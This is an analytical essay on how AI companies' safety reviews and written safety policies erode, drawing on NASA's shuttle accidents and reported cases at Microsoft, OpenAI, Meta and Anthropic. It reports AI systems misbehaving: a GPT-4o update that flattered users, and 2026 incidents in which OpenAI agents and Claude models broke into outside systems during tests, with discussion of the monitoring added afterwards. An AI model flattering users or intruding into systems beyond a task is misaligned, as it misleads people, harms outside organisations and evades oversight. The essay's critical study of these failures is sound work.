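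Investigators who work backwards from an explosion will usually find a waiver or an ignored memo. They would probably find similar documents for parts that never failed, if they looked. The official who signed the 1983 waiver recalled that people in the programme had considered the boosters one of their smallest worries. *Power to Explore*, NASA's history of the Marshall center, summarises the commission's verdict as a failure to prevent "a predictable accident", but the right warning is much easier to identify after the accident.

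Some of the danger was clear before the Challenger launch, not only in hindsight. In July 1985 the Thiokol engineer Roger Boisjoly warned his managers in writing that a joint failure could kill a crew. The night before the launch, Thiokol's engineers opposed flying in the cold, and they continued to oppose it after their managers reversed the company's position. NASA already had the data it needed to see how temperature affected the joints.

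A more serious weakness is that both accidents happened in one programme at one agency. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board's *History As Cause* (2003) applied the idea of normalized deviance to both, but Vaughan largely wrote that chapter herself, so it isn't independent support for her theory. The two cases show in detail how exceptions can lower standards, but not how often this happens.

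Some relaxations are sound. People often write safety rules before they have any experience, and may make them stricter than necessary. The space shuttle's designers required its tiles to withstand only tiny impacts, yet shuttles landed safely with an average of 143 dents. NASA was right to conclude that a shuttle could survive small dents, but it mistakenly extended this conclusion to pieces of foam as big as a briefcase.

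NASA made a similar mistake when it justified the booster joint partly by the success of the Titan III rocket. Titan had flown more than a thousand joints without a failure, a far better record than 24 flights. But Titan's insulation fitted more tightly, and its designers hadn't intended the O-ring to take the main pressure. An AI developer runs the same risk whenever it uses an older model's clean record as evidence that a newer, more capable one is safe.

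Frequent exceptions don't always lead to decline, either. Airlines may fly with certain broken equipment for a limited number of days, and flying hasn't visibly become more dangerous as a result. The number of exceptions a company grants is, by itself, a poor measure of how far its standards have eroded.

### Telling erosion from learning

An observer who sees the number of tests Tarn runs fall from sixty to forty-one can't tell from the numbers alone whether the company has become careless or has learned which tests matter. The written rule may not help either, because Tarn can change it. The observer would first need to know what Tarn did before each launch, including how many tests it finished and how many objections remained.

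A review of past launches needs to include the uneventful ones. The night before the Challenger disaster, managers looked at temperatures only for flights with O-ring damage and saw no pattern. If they had included the undamaged flights, they would have seen that all four launches at 63°F or below had damage in the joints between booster segments, compared with three of the 20 launches at 66°F or above. Challenger's joints were at about 31°F at launch.

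Uneven records can mislead too. Five of the seven known losses of foam from the ramp happened on Columbia's flights, but the Columbia Accident Investigation Board concluded that this was probably because Columbia had carried the right camera more often than most other shuttles. Similarly, the team at Tarn with the most recorded exceptions may be the most honest about recording them.

The observer would also need to know what evidence Tarn had before it relaxed the standard. Suppose Tarn had run all sixty tests on ten earlier models, and the last nineteen had never found a problem that the first forty-one missed. This would be evidence for dropping the nineteen, but the upper bound on the chance that they would reveal something new about the next model would still be 26 per cent. Lowering the bound to 1 per cent would take about 300 models, which no company has. For rare and severe harms,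 Tarn would need to show why the nineteen tests are unnecessary, for example because they repeat attacks that the other tests cover.

A company that is learning should also be able to say in advance what would prove it wrong. NASA did this when it accepted Thiokol's maximum of 0.090 inches for O-ring erosion. When a ring then eroded by 0.171 inches, NASA found an explanation and kept flying. An observer could list each limit and record whether the company stopped, tightened its rules or moved the limit after crossing it. If surprises only lead to looser limits, the company is probably not learning.

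Waiting for disasters is too slow, so the observer should count near misses, such as attacks that get past one safeguard before another stops them. At NASA, the share of flights with damaged seals rose steeply while every crew still returned safely. Fewer near misses at Tarn would be a good sign only if its staff were still looking for them as hard as before, because a company that runs fewer tests will also find fewer problems. It would also help to know whether staff fix the cause of an exception, renew the exception, or just delete it from a list.

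Tarn could test its own judgement by giving outside reviewers the files from old and recent launches in random order, with the dates and results removed. Removing the results would keep hindsight from influencing their answers. If the reviewers would have refused more of the recent launches than the old ones, the standard has probably fallen, even if nobody has been hurt.

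## When AI company leaders approved, overrode or skipped a review

Outsiders almost never see a company's complete internal records of a launch. They know about a few cases because directors fell out with a chief executive, reporters obtained internal documents, users complained or somebody sued. Several people involved in the earliest of these cases testified in spring 2026, when a California court heard Elon Musk's suit against OpenAI, which he co-founded, and its chief executive, Sam Altman. Other details come from anonymous employees or from the companies, which have an interest in how their mistakes are described.

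### Microsoft's test in India

In 2021 Microsoft and OpenAI set up a joint Deployment Safety Board to review powerful models before release. Microsoft (2023) described the arrangement to the British government ahead of that year's AI summit. The two companies had agreed on capability levels that would trigger a review before a model's first release or its later use in a product. Staff at both companies gave the board detailed documents on how they had found, measured and reduced the risks. Microsoft then ran a separate safety review of the finished product. The company said the joint board had already reviewed several models, including GPT-4.

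By then Microsoft had also tested GPT-4 through Bing on people in India who didn't know they were using it, according to Madhyamam's *India was first GPT-4 test market without users knowing, report claims*, which summarises a New Yorker investigation from April 2026. Microsoft reportedly ran the test in 2022 against OpenAI's advice and without the board's clearance. If that is right, it was a bypass, much like Tarn's head of product switching on the model on Sunday night. Madhyamam doesn't name who at Microsoft made the decision.

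Microsoft's account of its test in India changed over time. In early 2023, after a journalist published his disturbing conversations with Bing's chatbot, the company told Semafor that it had begun testing a chat feature in India in late 2020, "based on earlier models". That may accurately describe how the testing began, but few readers would have guessed that the tests later used GPT-4. In 2024 Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, said some staff thought Microsoft had put a newer GPT-4 into Bing before anyone had tested it properly. Platformer's *What aren’t the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?* noted that this was his only specific complaint in the article that reported it, and that Microsoft denied it. A Microsoft spokesman also told the New York Times that the Indian tests had not involved GPT-4, but the company later confirmed that they had.

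Microsoft has confirmed which model it used. The claims that OpenAI objected and that the board hadn't cleared the test still depend on journalists' sources and statements by former OpenAI directors.

Microsoft could do this because it ran Bing itself. When one partner already has the model and the servers, a joint board's refusal works only if that partner respects it. The people in India were real users, and the two companies had agreed to hold the review before the first release, though Microsoft may have thought of the test as a small experiment before the real release.

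*OpenAI warned Microsoft to go slow on integrating its AI into Bing* (Lokmat Times, 2023), citing the Wall Street Journal, reports that OpenAI also advised Microsoft about the wider launch, warning that it might take time to reduce the chatbot's inaccurate and strange answers. Microsoft went ahead, and the strange answers soon made headlines. In its statement to the British government, Microsoft said that experts had spent several rounds trying to make the product misbehave before a limited preview, and that it released the chatbot in stages to fix problems before more people used it.

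Nobody has announced a change to the joint board's procedure as a result of the Indian test. Jacob Hilton, a former OpenAI researcher, told the New Yorker that the episode was "kind of completely ignored".

### What OpenAI's directors heard

A board can reverse a release only if it knows about it. Madhyamam reports that Tasha McCauley, then a director of OpenAI, learned of the Indian test informally after a board meeting at which Altman hadn't mentioned it. It isn't clear how much Altman knew at that point. Madhyamam also reports that OpenAI's leaders weren't told of the test at the time, which is hard to reconcile with OpenAI having advised against it, unless the advice came from more junior staff.

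*The Fall and Rise of Sam Altman*, a summary of a book by the Wall Street Journal reporter Keach Hagey, says that in the winter of 2022 Altman told the directors the joint safety board had approved three "somewhat controversial" additions to GPT-4. Helen Toner, another director, later found that it had approved only one. Both accounts could presumably be checked against the safety board's records, but neither OpenAI nor Microsoft has published them.

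Toner said in an interview transcribed in Metacast's *What really went down at OpenAI and the future of regulation* that Altman had several times given the board inaccurate information about OpenAI's few formal safety processes. She said this made it "basically impossible" for the directors to know how well those processes worked, and that the board found out about ChatGPT's release from Twitter. Shivon Zilis, a director at the time of that release, testified that the board had "voiced extreme concern" about it, according to Khaleej Times' *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos'* (2026). Zilis has four children with Musk and works for one of his companies, so she wasn't a neutral witness in his lawsuit.

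Accounts of a later model, GPT-4 Turbo, conflict. According to Piedmont Exedra, Musk's lawyer, Steven Molo, contended that Altman had released it without a safety review after falsely telling others that it didn't need one. The Next Web's *Nadella feared Microsoft would become 'the next IBM'* reports McCauley's evidence that Altman falsely claimed OpenAI's lawyers had cleared a launch of GPT-4 Turbo in India without the safety board's review. That version probably combines two events, because OpenAI announced GPT-4 Turbo about a year after the Indian test. The difference matters because a colleague who is falsely told that a model needs no review may still check and send it to the board.

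Molo asked David Schizer, a former dean of Columbia Law School whom Musk's side paid $1,500 an hour, to assume that Molo's version was true. Schizer replied that a board couldn't accept such conduct even if the model turned out to be safe. He was a paid witness commenting on unproven facts, but the rule is sensible. Directors who forgive a skipped review because nothing went wrong are reasoning as NASA did when it accepted burnt seals on the shuttle because earlier flights had landed safely.

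The directors fired Altman in November 2023. *Sam Altman defends himself as a ‘honest and trustworthy businessperson’* (Ortutay and O'Brien, 2026) reports Toner's evidence that there was no single cause, but a pattern involving "his honesty and candor, his resistance of board oversight". McCauley said the board doubted that it could trust what Altman told it. Ilya Sutskever, an OpenAI co-founder and fellow director, had written a memo accusing Altman of "a consistent pattern of lying". He confirms in the *Ilya Sutskever deposition transcript* that this was his view at the time.

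Altman told the court that he disagreed with testimony depicting him as dishonest. Some of his critics also had mixed feelings about removing him. Mira Murati, then the chief technology officer, testified that he had sometimes deceived her, but she had wanted him to stay because she feared the company would fall apart. Sutskever signed a letter asking for Altman's return. He testified that he wanted to keep the company from being destroyed, a reason that has no bearing on whether the memo was accurate.

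The trial didn't settle these questions. KTVU's *Live updates* reported that an advisory jury sided with OpenAI and the judge dismissed Musk's claims. But Musk had sued over OpenAI's change from a charity into a business, and the court could reject those claims without deciding what Altman had told the directors about safety reviews.

Altman returned within days, and Toner and McCauley left the board. Rosie Campbell, who worked on OpenAI's preparations for more advanced AI, testified that she worried the new directors lacked their predecessors' safety experience. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, had suggested candidates for the new board, and Musk's lawyer asked him in court why none of them came from a safety background, according to GeekWire. Nadella said that Altman had started those discussions and that the board could have ignored his suggestions. Even so, Nadella was helping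 to choose OpenAI's directors after Microsoft had reportedly bypassed the joint safety board.

Toner's evidence also gives some reason to think the skipped reviews might have made the models little safer. According to Lopatto (2026), she said AI development was "more like alchemy than chemistry", with no clear way to test for safety, and described the safety board's methods as becoming "somewhat less slapdash" over time. But with a review, the directors would at least have known that someone had looked at the model and what that person had concluded.

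### One week for GPT-4o

OpenAI released GPT-4o in May 2024, about five months after it published the first version of its Preparedness Framework. The release was the company's first major chance to apply the framework, which called for human evaluators, including biologists with experience beyond a doctorate, and for outside auditors if the risks looked high enough. The testers compressed the evaluations into a single week despite complaints from employees, according to a report in the Sun Journal. Many employees expected the model to pass but were dismayed that the company treated its new procedure as an afterthought.

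OpenAI told the Washington Post that it hadn't cut corners on safety, but recognised that the launch had been stressful for its teams. An anonymous member of the testing team said that a week had been enough to finish the tests, but that the timing was squeezed and the company was rethinking its approach.

These statements can all be true. Nobody has shown that OpenAI skipped a required test, so on the known facts the launch didn't bypass review. It's also unclear whether the leadership, which had the final say, overrode its formal advisers. Employees complained about the schedule, but the public doesn't know what the advisers recommended.

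The one-week schedule was still risky because it would work only if the first results were reassuring. The framework required the most demanding checks only if those results looked worrying, and a company can't find outside auditors, brief them and wait for their findings in a few days. Everyone doing the tests on such a schedule knows that worrying results mean somebody has to postpone the launch.

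Jan Leike, who had helped lead OpenAI's research on controlling very capable AI, resigned days after the launch of GPT-4o and wrote that safety culture and processes had "taken a backseat". In June, several current and former employees signed an open letter asking AI companies to let their staff warn the public about risks. Lawsuits over the model have since cited its shortened testing.

OpenAI's testing seems to have become rushed again. In April 2025 the Financial Times, citing eight people familiar with the matter, reported that OpenAI's testers had recently had only a few days to check new models, much less time than in the past. Storyboard18, which relayed the report, noted that OpenAI was about to release o3. OpenAI said automated tests had made its evaluations more efficient. That is plausible, since a computer can run thousands of attacks overnight. But automation mostly saves time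 on known dangers, and it doesn't give people more time to think about a result they can't explain.

### The update that felt slightly off

The clearest account of leaders going ahead with a release despite doubts comes from OpenAI. On 25 April 2025, it finished releasing an update to GPT-4o that made ChatGPT flatter users, praise bad ideas, validate people's doubts and fuel their anger. OpenAI began withdrawing the update three days later, and in early May it published an explanation of what had gone wrong.

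The update had gone through OpenAI's usual checks. It scored well on standard tests, and the small group of users who tried it seemed to like it. Some of the expert testers, who talk to each new version before release, said that its behaviour felt slightly off. They hadn't specifically identified flattery as the problem, and OpenAI had no test that measured it. OpenAI released the update on the basis of the test scores and the users' response, and later said that this was the wrong call.

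This was closer to an override than anything known about the launch a year earlier, although the testers had only expressed unease, not formally recommended a delay. OpenAI wrote that "we" decided to launch, but didn't name the person who made the decision.

The users' approval was almost worthless as evidence that the model wasn't too flattering. People enjoy flattery, so a flattering model should do well when users compare it with an honest one. OpenAI had also added a new training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and it concluded that this had probably weakened the signals that kept flattery in check. The decision looked reasonable at the time because data supported it, while the objection to it rested on a feeling.

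A vague warning can be very useful in that situation. Suppose that one in 20 of Tarn's updates has a serious fault that users like, and that its expert testers say something feels off about 60 per cent of the faulty updates and 10 per cent of the sound ones. In 1,000 updates, they would flag 30 of the 50 faulty ones and 95 of the 950 sound ones. A warning would therefore raise the chance that an update is faulty from 5 per cent to 24 per cent (30 in 125). Most warnings would still be false alarms, but a chance of nearly one in four is a good reason to spend a few more days finding out what the testers had noticed.

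OpenAI changed its rules and said it would explicitly approve a model's behaviour before each launch. It committed to treating problems with personality, reliability or deception as reasons to block a release, even if the evidence was only qualitative and the user tests looked good. It also promised to give more weight to the expert testers, let some users try updates early if they wished, and announce even subtle changes. It started building tests for flattery.

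OpenAI's response is better than most of the others here because it said which evidence it had misjudged and changed how much that evidence should count. The commitment to block is firm, but someone still has to judge whether a tester's unease points to a real problem, and an executive with a launch date and good metrics can still dismiss it as fussiness.

### Meta's written permission

At Meta, the problem was in the rules themselves. In August 2025, Reuters reported on an internal document of more than 200 pages that told staff and contractors what the company's chatbots were allowed to say. It allowed a chatbot to engage a child in conversations that were "romantic or sensual" and to help a user argue that black people are less intelligent than white people. The document still banned some responses, such as describing a child under 13 as sexually desirable.

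According to the document, Meta's chief ethicist and its legal, public policy and engineering staff had approved the standards. An employee checking a chatbot reply that followed them therefore had no violation to report. This makes written permission more dangerous than a bad decision about a single launch. It can cover millions of conversations, and the people who apply it may never meet those who approved it.

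Meta confirmed the document was genuine. After Reuters asked about the passages on romantic conversations with children, the company removed them. Its spokesman, Andy Stone, said the examples were wrong and inconsistent with Meta's policies, and that such conversations should never have been allowed. He acknowledged that the company had enforced its rules inconsistently.

It's hard to see how a mistake of this kind could get past so many people. Perhaps each of them read only the parts that concerned their own job. A lawyer may have checked whether the rules were legal and an engineer whether they were precise enough to train a model on, while everyone assumed that someone else had asked whether they were decent. People may also have read the passage and accepted it because they were comparing it with something worse. A list of departments that signed doesn't show which of these happened.

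In January 2026 Reuters reported on internal messages that New Mexico's attorney general had filed in a child safety case against Meta. The state alleged that Mark Zuckerberg, the chief executive, had rejected his safety staff's advice on companion chatbots. Some of those staff had objected to chatbots built for romantic and sexual conversation. One employee wrote that colleagues had pushed for parental controls that could turn the chatbots off. According to the employee, the managers in charge of the technology refused and cited a decision by Zuckerberg.

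Meta said the state had picked documents selectively. It argued that the same papers showed Zuckerberg directing that younger users shouldn't have access to explicit chatbots, and that adults shouldn't be able to create romantic characters under 18. The filing included no messages written by Zuckerberg, only other people's accounts of his decisions. Those messages were more about the products and their controls than about the wording of the standards. They are some evidence that he overrode his safety staff, but they don't show that he read the sentence about children. The same month, Meta suspended teenagers' access to its AI characters while it worked on a new version.

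### When a test reached real systems

The approvals behind the 2026 security incidents are the least well documented, because they were for tests, not products. When OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July, the monitoring that might have caught them wasn't running. According to Constantin, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, said this was because the company had underestimated what the model could do.

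Pachocki, a senior figure at OpenAI, answered candidly, but the explanation doesn't reveal who decided that the model could run in that test without monitoring, or whether anyone had advised against it. The reasoning was also circular. OpenAI left the model unmonitored because it didn't think the model was capable of much, and without monitoring, OpenAI took longer to discover that the model was more capable than it had thought.

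Afterwards OpenAI required monitoring during reinforcement learning on any model at least as capable as one called Sol, and whenever its newer model, Astra, used tools. The monitoring system examines every token, a small chunk of text, and aims to raise an alert within 30 minutes. OpenAI also paused some training. Under the new rule, nobody has to predict whether a particular model in this group will be dangerous before turning on the monitors, though someone still has to judge how capable a new model is.

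Anthropic disclosed that month that its Claude models had broken into three outside organisations during misconfigured evaluations. In a letter to Congress, it wrote that the incidents were "best understood as a consequence of the misconfiguration", rather than as evidence that the models had bad goals. It later backed away from that explanation. Nathan Calvin, an AI safety advocate, included the letter among several complaints about the company in an exchange that Mowshowitz discusses. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, replied to Calvin. Mowshowitz reads the reply as agreeing that the letter could have been handled better and taking responsibility for it, while suggesting that a company shouldn't expect to avoid every mistake.

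"Misconfiguration" explains only how the model could reach the outside world, not why it attacked what it found there, or why it didn't stop if there were signs that the target was real. A model told to attack a practice target may break into a real company without intending harm if it believes that everything it can reach is part of the exercise. To learn why the model acted as it did, investigators would need to read what it wrote as it worked.

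The word also affects what people think needs fixing. An engineer can quickly correct a setting, but if the model's own behaviour was part of the cause, every product built on that model is in question, along with the decisions of the people who approved those products. A company writing to legislators therefore has an interest in blaming a setting, even if it sincerely believes that explanation. Even if the test was misconfigured, someone configured it and someone let it start without checking, and neither company has publicly identified those people.

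### What the cases share

| Case | Kind of decision | Who made it, as far as the public knows | The company's explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 in India, 2022 | Reported bypass | Someone at Microsoft | Microsoft denied using GPT-4, then confirmed it |
| GPT-4o, 2024 | Approval after hurried tests | OpenAI's leadership | The launch was stressful but nobody cut corners |
| GPT-4o update, 2025 | Launch despite testers' unease | "We" | OpenAI gave too much weight to good numbers |
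| Meta's chatbot standards | Written approval | Legal, policy and engineering staff, with Zuckerberg's role in dispute | The examples were erroneous |
| OpenAI's agents at Hugging Face, 2026 | Test without monitoring | Not known | OpenAI underestimated the model |
| Claude in outside systems, 2026 | Misconfigured tests | Not known | Misconfiguration, an account that Anthropic later walked back |

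In most of these cases, someone had doubts beforehand. OpenAI reportedly advised against the Indian test, employees complained about the one week allowed for testing GPT-4o, testers thought the 2025 update felt off, and some of Meta's safety staff objected to its companion chatbots. But the companies had no rule requiring a delay when someone raised a concern, so executives weighed each warning against the other considerations in a launch.

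The two security incidents differ in that no warning about them is publicly known. If nobody noticed a problem, more freedom to object wouldn't have helped, but a fixed requirement to monitor every capable model might have.

Companies' explanations tend to leave out the person who gave approval. Pachocki and Amodei both answered publicly for their companies' actions, which is more than most executives did, but neither was known to have made the decision he was explaining. In other cases, companies blamed a partner, a set of numbers, some stray examples or a setting. Many of these explanations are partly true, but they are also easier to give than a colleague's name.

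Most of the people known to have left had objected. Toner and McCauley lost their struggle with Altman and left the board. Leike resigned, and Campbell left after OpenAI dissolved her team. No one is publicly known to have lost a job for approving any of these activities. This doesn't prove that companies punish caution, because Leike and Campbell chose to go and a company may discipline people privately, but an employee deciding whether to object to the next launch can see only what happened in public.

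When a company did change its rules, it was usually responding to its most recent failure. OpenAI started testing for flattery after one of its models flattered users, and made monitoring compulsory after an unmonitored model escaped. These changes are sensible, but the next failure will probably involve something nobody has thought to measure yet, so OpenAI's promise to take its testers' vague impressions seriously may matter more than any of the new tests.

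### The launches nobody hears about

A list like this can't show how often leaders make bad decisions, because bad decisions are much more likely to become public. Suppose a company makes 200 risky approvals and 10 of them turn out badly. If half of those 10 become public, but only one in a hundred of the others, people will hear about five approvals that turned out badly and about two that didn't. Around 70 per cent of the known approvals will have turned out badly, compared with 5 per cent of all the approvals.

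When an executive cancels a launch on a reviewer's advice, outsiders are even less likely to find out, because there is no product for users to complain about and usually nobody has a reason to sue. The cases that do become known are often disclosed by the company itself. In his reply to Calvin, Amodei pointed out that Anthropic had its first Mythos-class models in February 2026 but held back their general release until June, when it had stronger safeguards against cyberattacks. He said the delay probably lost the company much of its lead. He may well be right, but he was choosing examples to defend his company, as Calvin had chosen examples to criticise it.

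The sources are selective in other ways too. Much of the evidence about OpenAI's directors comes from people who lost a fight with Altman, or from a trial in which his accuser ran a rival company. The evidence against Zuckerberg comes from a state that was suing Meta. Some of these claims have held up, including one about GPT-4 that Microsoft had denied. But the sources probably underrepresent launches where the reviewers and the chief executive agreed and everything went well, because nobody was paying lawyers to find them.

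The public record of the joint safety board's decisions has large gaps. Microsoft said that the board had reviewed several models but did not say whether it had refused any. If Hagey's account is right, the board had approved only one of three additions to GPT-4, so it had withheld approval from the other two, at least for a time. That may be the best evidence that the board ever restrained anyone, and the public knows about it only because a director came to believe that Altman had given her a different account of the approvals.

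## How developers' written safety rules have changed since 2023

Anyone can read the safety rules that a launch was supposed to follow, but few outsiders have seen the internal documents behind it. Anthropic keeps every version of its Responsible Scaling Policy online, with dated notes on what it changed. Readers can compare the versions to see when the company lowered a written standard and what reason it gave. These changes are only part of the evidence for erosion in safety standards, because staff may apply a stricter or looser standard in practice.

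Anthropic published its first written safety rules in September 2023. They defined AI Safety Levels, which set the safeguards required for each level of dangerous capability. Under these rules, Anthropic would pause development and deployment if a model was about to reach a level and the safeguards weren't ready. OpenAI published its first framework that December. The table lists the main changes since then and the explanation that seems to fit each one best.

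| Date and company | Old rule | New rule | Stated reason | Direction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Oct 2024, Anthropic | Full tests after three months of improvements to a model | Full tests after six months | Teams tested often instead of testing well | Looser, probably learning |
| Oct 2024, Anthropic | Relax safeguards because of a rival only in an extreme emergency | Relax them if a rival nears a danger threshold without equivalent safeguards | None in its summary of changes | Looser, response to competition |
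| Oct 2024, Anthropic | No threshold for AI that speeds up AI research | A new threshold for such models | Progress could outrun safety testing | Stricter, learning |
| Mar 2025, Anthropic | Define the next level's tests before building models at the current level | Reconsider all thresholds when upgrading safeguards | Dangerous abilities don't arrive in neat levels | Looser, unclear |
| Apr 2025, OpenAI | No clause on rivals | May relax safeguards if a rival releases a dangerous model without them | The rival may already have raised the risk | Looser, response to competition |
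| May 2025, Anthropic | Security may ignore only highly sophisticated insiders working for a state | Security may ignore all sophisticated insiders and all those working for a state | Theft by staff adds little risk | Looser, possibly erosion |
| Feb 2026, Anthropic | Pause if safeguards can't keep risk acceptable | No general promise to pause | Pausing alone could make the world less safe | Looser, competition and probably erosion |
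| Feb 2026, Anthropic | Make a case on misalignment once a model can do a junior researcher's job | A higher threshold, with no such promise | Costly thresholds tempt a company to deny crossing them | Looser, possibly erosion |
| Feb 2026, Anthropic | No regular report on overall risk | A Risk Report every three to six months | The public should know how the company judges risk | Stricter |
| Nov 2026, OpenAI | No general use of safety cases | Safety cases and stronger evidence of good behaviour during training | Safety has to keep ahead of capabilities | Stricter, learning from failure |
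| Nov 2026, Anthropic | New models could help build their successors at once | A 14-day wait | To stop AI improving itself without people | Stricter, voluntary |

Most of the rules Anthropic has loosened concern when it must stop or add safeguards. Apart from the 2024 threshold and the recent waiting period, the rules it has tightened mostly concern what it must document and share with others. These reporting rules are valuable, but a company can follow them and still go ahead with a risky deployment.

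### Deadlines, buffers and insiders

When Anthropic replaced its first policy in October 2024, it admitted that it had not fully followed the old one. It had finished its latest tests three days late. Some tests had left out basic ways of drawing out a model's abilities, such as letting it reason step by step. In one area, the tests weren't designed to confirm that the model was still a safe distance from the danger threshold. The policy measured that distance as a sixfold increase in scale.

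Anthropic's new policy doubled the interval between tests and dropped the sixfold buffer. This looks like Tarn's Saturday rewrite, because Anthropic changed the rules after failing to meet them. But Anthropic disclosed the failures and had good reasons for the changes. The short deadline had pushed teams to run frequent tests at the expense of better ones, and nobody could estimate the buffer with confidence. The case that Anthropic changed the rules because of what it had learned would be much stronger with evidence that the slower tests found problems the rushed ones had missed.

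Anthropic said it had learned from the experience to make its policies more flexible and to track compliance better. These aims conflict, because a flexible rule is harder to break and violations of it are harder to detect. The board also no longer approves tests in advance, because Anthropic decided that its best tests changed too often for that.

In March 2025 the company dropped its promise to define the tests for the next safety level before building models that needed the current one. The promise would have required it to decide what counted as dangerous before it was close to having such a model, when it had less reason to choose a convenient answer.

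Anthropic amended its safety rules on 14 May 2025, shortly before its third-level safeguards took effect. Those safeguards are meant partly to prevent theft of a model's weights. Previously, the only employees Anthropic did not have to defend against were highly sophisticated insiders whom a government had compromised. A new footnote extended this exemption to any sophisticated insider and any insider whom a government had compromised.

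Anthropic argued that the main danger at this level was many people getting help with weapons from an unguarded model. It considered this more likely to happen through a trick that defeated the safeguards than through an employee stealing the model, which few employees could do. This is plausible, but even a few potential thieves can pose a significant risk. If 20 people could steal the weights and each had a 1 in 1,000 chance of doing so in a given year, the annual chance of theft would be about 2 per cent.

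The timing is suspicious because the standard became easier to meet just before Anthropic had to meet it, though companies often discover that a rule is badly written when they prepare to apply it. The available evidence doesn't show whether Anthropic could have satisfied the old footnote on the day the safeguards took effect. If it could have, the amendment made little difference, but otherwise the amendment kept the company from breaching the standard.

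### Why Anthropic stopped promising to pause

Version 3.0 of the policy, which took effect on 24 February 2026, removed the promise to pause. Anthropic justified the change as a response to a collective action problem, where each company's sensible choice depends on what the others do. The old policy committed Anthropic to keeping the risk from its own models acceptable whatever its rivals did, but the public cares about the total risk from all developers. Anthropic argued that if it stopped to build safeguards while others carried on, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace. It would lose its ability to do safety research and benefit the public, and the world could end up less safe. Anthropic conceded that this situation had not yet arisen, but thought it likely enough to prepare for.

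The company therefore separated what it would do regardless of its rivals from what it thinks the whole industry should do. It promised to keep its existing protections against biological and chemical weapons. For more capable models, it recommended much stronger measures, including security good enough to stop some of the world's most capable hackers, but wrote that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally". It thinks the best solution is probably for outside bodies to decide which developers must prove their systems safe and whether the proof is adequate.

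A second argument is that the old rules discouraged honesty. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by Williams and Freund for the research organisation GovAI, explains that Anthropic had a reason not to admit that a model had crossed a threshold, since doing so could trigger expensive safeguards or even a pause. Under the new rules, Anthropic can describe a risk as unacceptably high for the industry and still proceed.

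If one developer pauses alone, the effect on safety depends on how the others respond. Suppose four developers, Tarn and three rivals, each serve a quarter of all users. Tarn's model causes one serious incident a year and each rival's causes two, for a total of seven. If Tarn withdraws and its users split evenly among the rivals, the total rises to eight. If its withdrawal also embarrasses one rival into adopting equally good safeguards, the total falls to about 6.7. Anthropic's argument depends on the first outcome being more likely than the second.

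The argument is also weaker for accidents that can happen without customers using the model. Suppose each of the four companies has a 1 per cent chance a year of losing control of a model during training. The chance that at least one of them does is 3.9 per cent, falling to 3.0 per cent if Tarn stops. Stopping would then increase the overall risk only if losing Tarn's safety research raised each rival's risk above about 1.3 per cent. That could happen, but Tarn would need to show that its research helps its rivals that much.

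### The promise and its price

Critics object that Anthropic withdrew the promise just as it was beginning to matter. The best evidence is a statement Anthropic published on 10 February 2026, two weeks before the new policy. Under the old policy, once a model could do all the work of an entry-level researcher at the company, Anthropic had to identify the main risks from a model with bad goals and explain how it had dealt with them. In the statement, Anthropic judged that Claude Opus 4.6 had not reached that threshold, but said that ruling this out with confidence was "becoming increasingly difficult".

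Version 3.0 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy replaced the old threshold with one that applies only when a model could compress two years of AI progress, at the pace of 2018 to 2024, into one. It also dropped the promise to show that Anthropic had dealt with the risk, though it kept much of the documentation. Anthropic had published a report on the sabotage risks of Opus 4.6 without admitting that the model had crossed the old threshold, and its Risk Reports can include much of the same analysis.

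Williams and Freund note that many people had understood the pause as a binding promise, and that Anthropic hadn't corrected them. The promise was weaker than it looked, because a footnote allowed the company to lower its safeguards if competitors didn't match them. Even so, it made a reckless launch more embarrassing. An actual pause would also have shown governments that Anthropic took the danger seriously, which a long report is unlikely to do as well. Williams and Freund worry that companies that copied Anthropic's framework will copy the retreat but not the new reports.

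They disliked the change at first but still came to view it fairly favourably. They think Anthropic had three options: keep the promise and fall behind, keep it and use the footnote to escape it, or drop it openly and explain why. They prefer the third, partly because the second would have tempted Anthropic to argue that its models added little risk even when they added a lot. Anthropic also didn't weaken any existing safeguard.

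But Anthropic could have made other promises that it could keep. Williams and Freund suggest requiring board approval before launching any model above a certain capability level, or setting a minimum number of staff for safety goals. The collective-action argument doesn't justify leaving these out, since waiting a few days for the board wouldn't let a reckless rival take over the industry.

Anthropic explained this change as a response to competition, but it probably also eroded the written standard. Anthropic had learned that the old rule might be a burden to keep, but it didn't claim to have learned that the danger was smaller. To judge the critics' claim about timing, an observer would need to know what Anthropic's staff expected in late 2025. The critics are right if staff thought the company would soon fail to meet the next level's requirements. If staff expected to meet them comfortably,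 Anthropic gave up a promise it could have kept with little difficulty.

The later updates have been smaller. In April 2026 Anthropic clarified that it could pause whenever it thought this appropriate, even if the policy didn't require it. That freedom is useful, but it creates no obligation that Anthropic could be accused of breaking. Another update that month tightened the policy by giving the Long-Term Benefit Trust its say over outside reviews. In May Anthropic revised its threshold for new kinds of biological and chemical weapons "to better track the threat model of concern", which could describe either a stricter or a looser threshold.

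### Promises that depend on rivals

Williams and Freund trace Anthropic's exception for competitors to its 2023 policy, which allowed the company to loosen its restrictions in an "extreme emergency", for example if a clearly bad actor was about to cause a global catastrophe and AI could help stop it. The 2024 version required much less, only that another developer had passed one of Anthropic's thresholds, or was about to, without equivalent safeguards. Anthropic said it would then press the US government to act.

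Version 3.0 reversed the starting point. Before, Anthropic began with strong safeguards and could lower them if rivals were careless. Now it begins with weaker ones and promises to raise them in three situations:

- If it has a model that could dramatically speed up research and clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one, it will delay until it can make a strong case that the catastrophic risk is contained. The promise lapses once Anthropic no longer believes it has a significant lead.
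- If it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make that case, it will match their overall level of safety, and will delay if necessary.
- If a competitor adopts a significantly better safeguard that Anthropic could copy at similar cost, Anthropic will make a significant effort to match it but won't necessarily delay.

Each promise applies only when Anthropic has good evidence about its rivals, and the company admits that it often won't have enough. Suppose Tarn has three rivals, all of them careful, and a 50 per cent chance of getting strong evidence of this for each one. If the chances are independent, it will have strong evidence about all three only one time in eight. The rest of the time it has to use its own judgement, and the stricter promise doesn't clearly apply.

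OpenAI's April 2025 clause reverses the burden of proof by requiring OpenAI to confirm what a rival has done before relaxing any safeguards. This is a better default because the safeguards stay in place when information is lacking. When Anthropic relies on its rivals' risks to justify going ahead, its Risk Report must compare its safeguards with theirs and describe what it did to warn the public and encourage regulation.

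### OpenAI's missing rewrite

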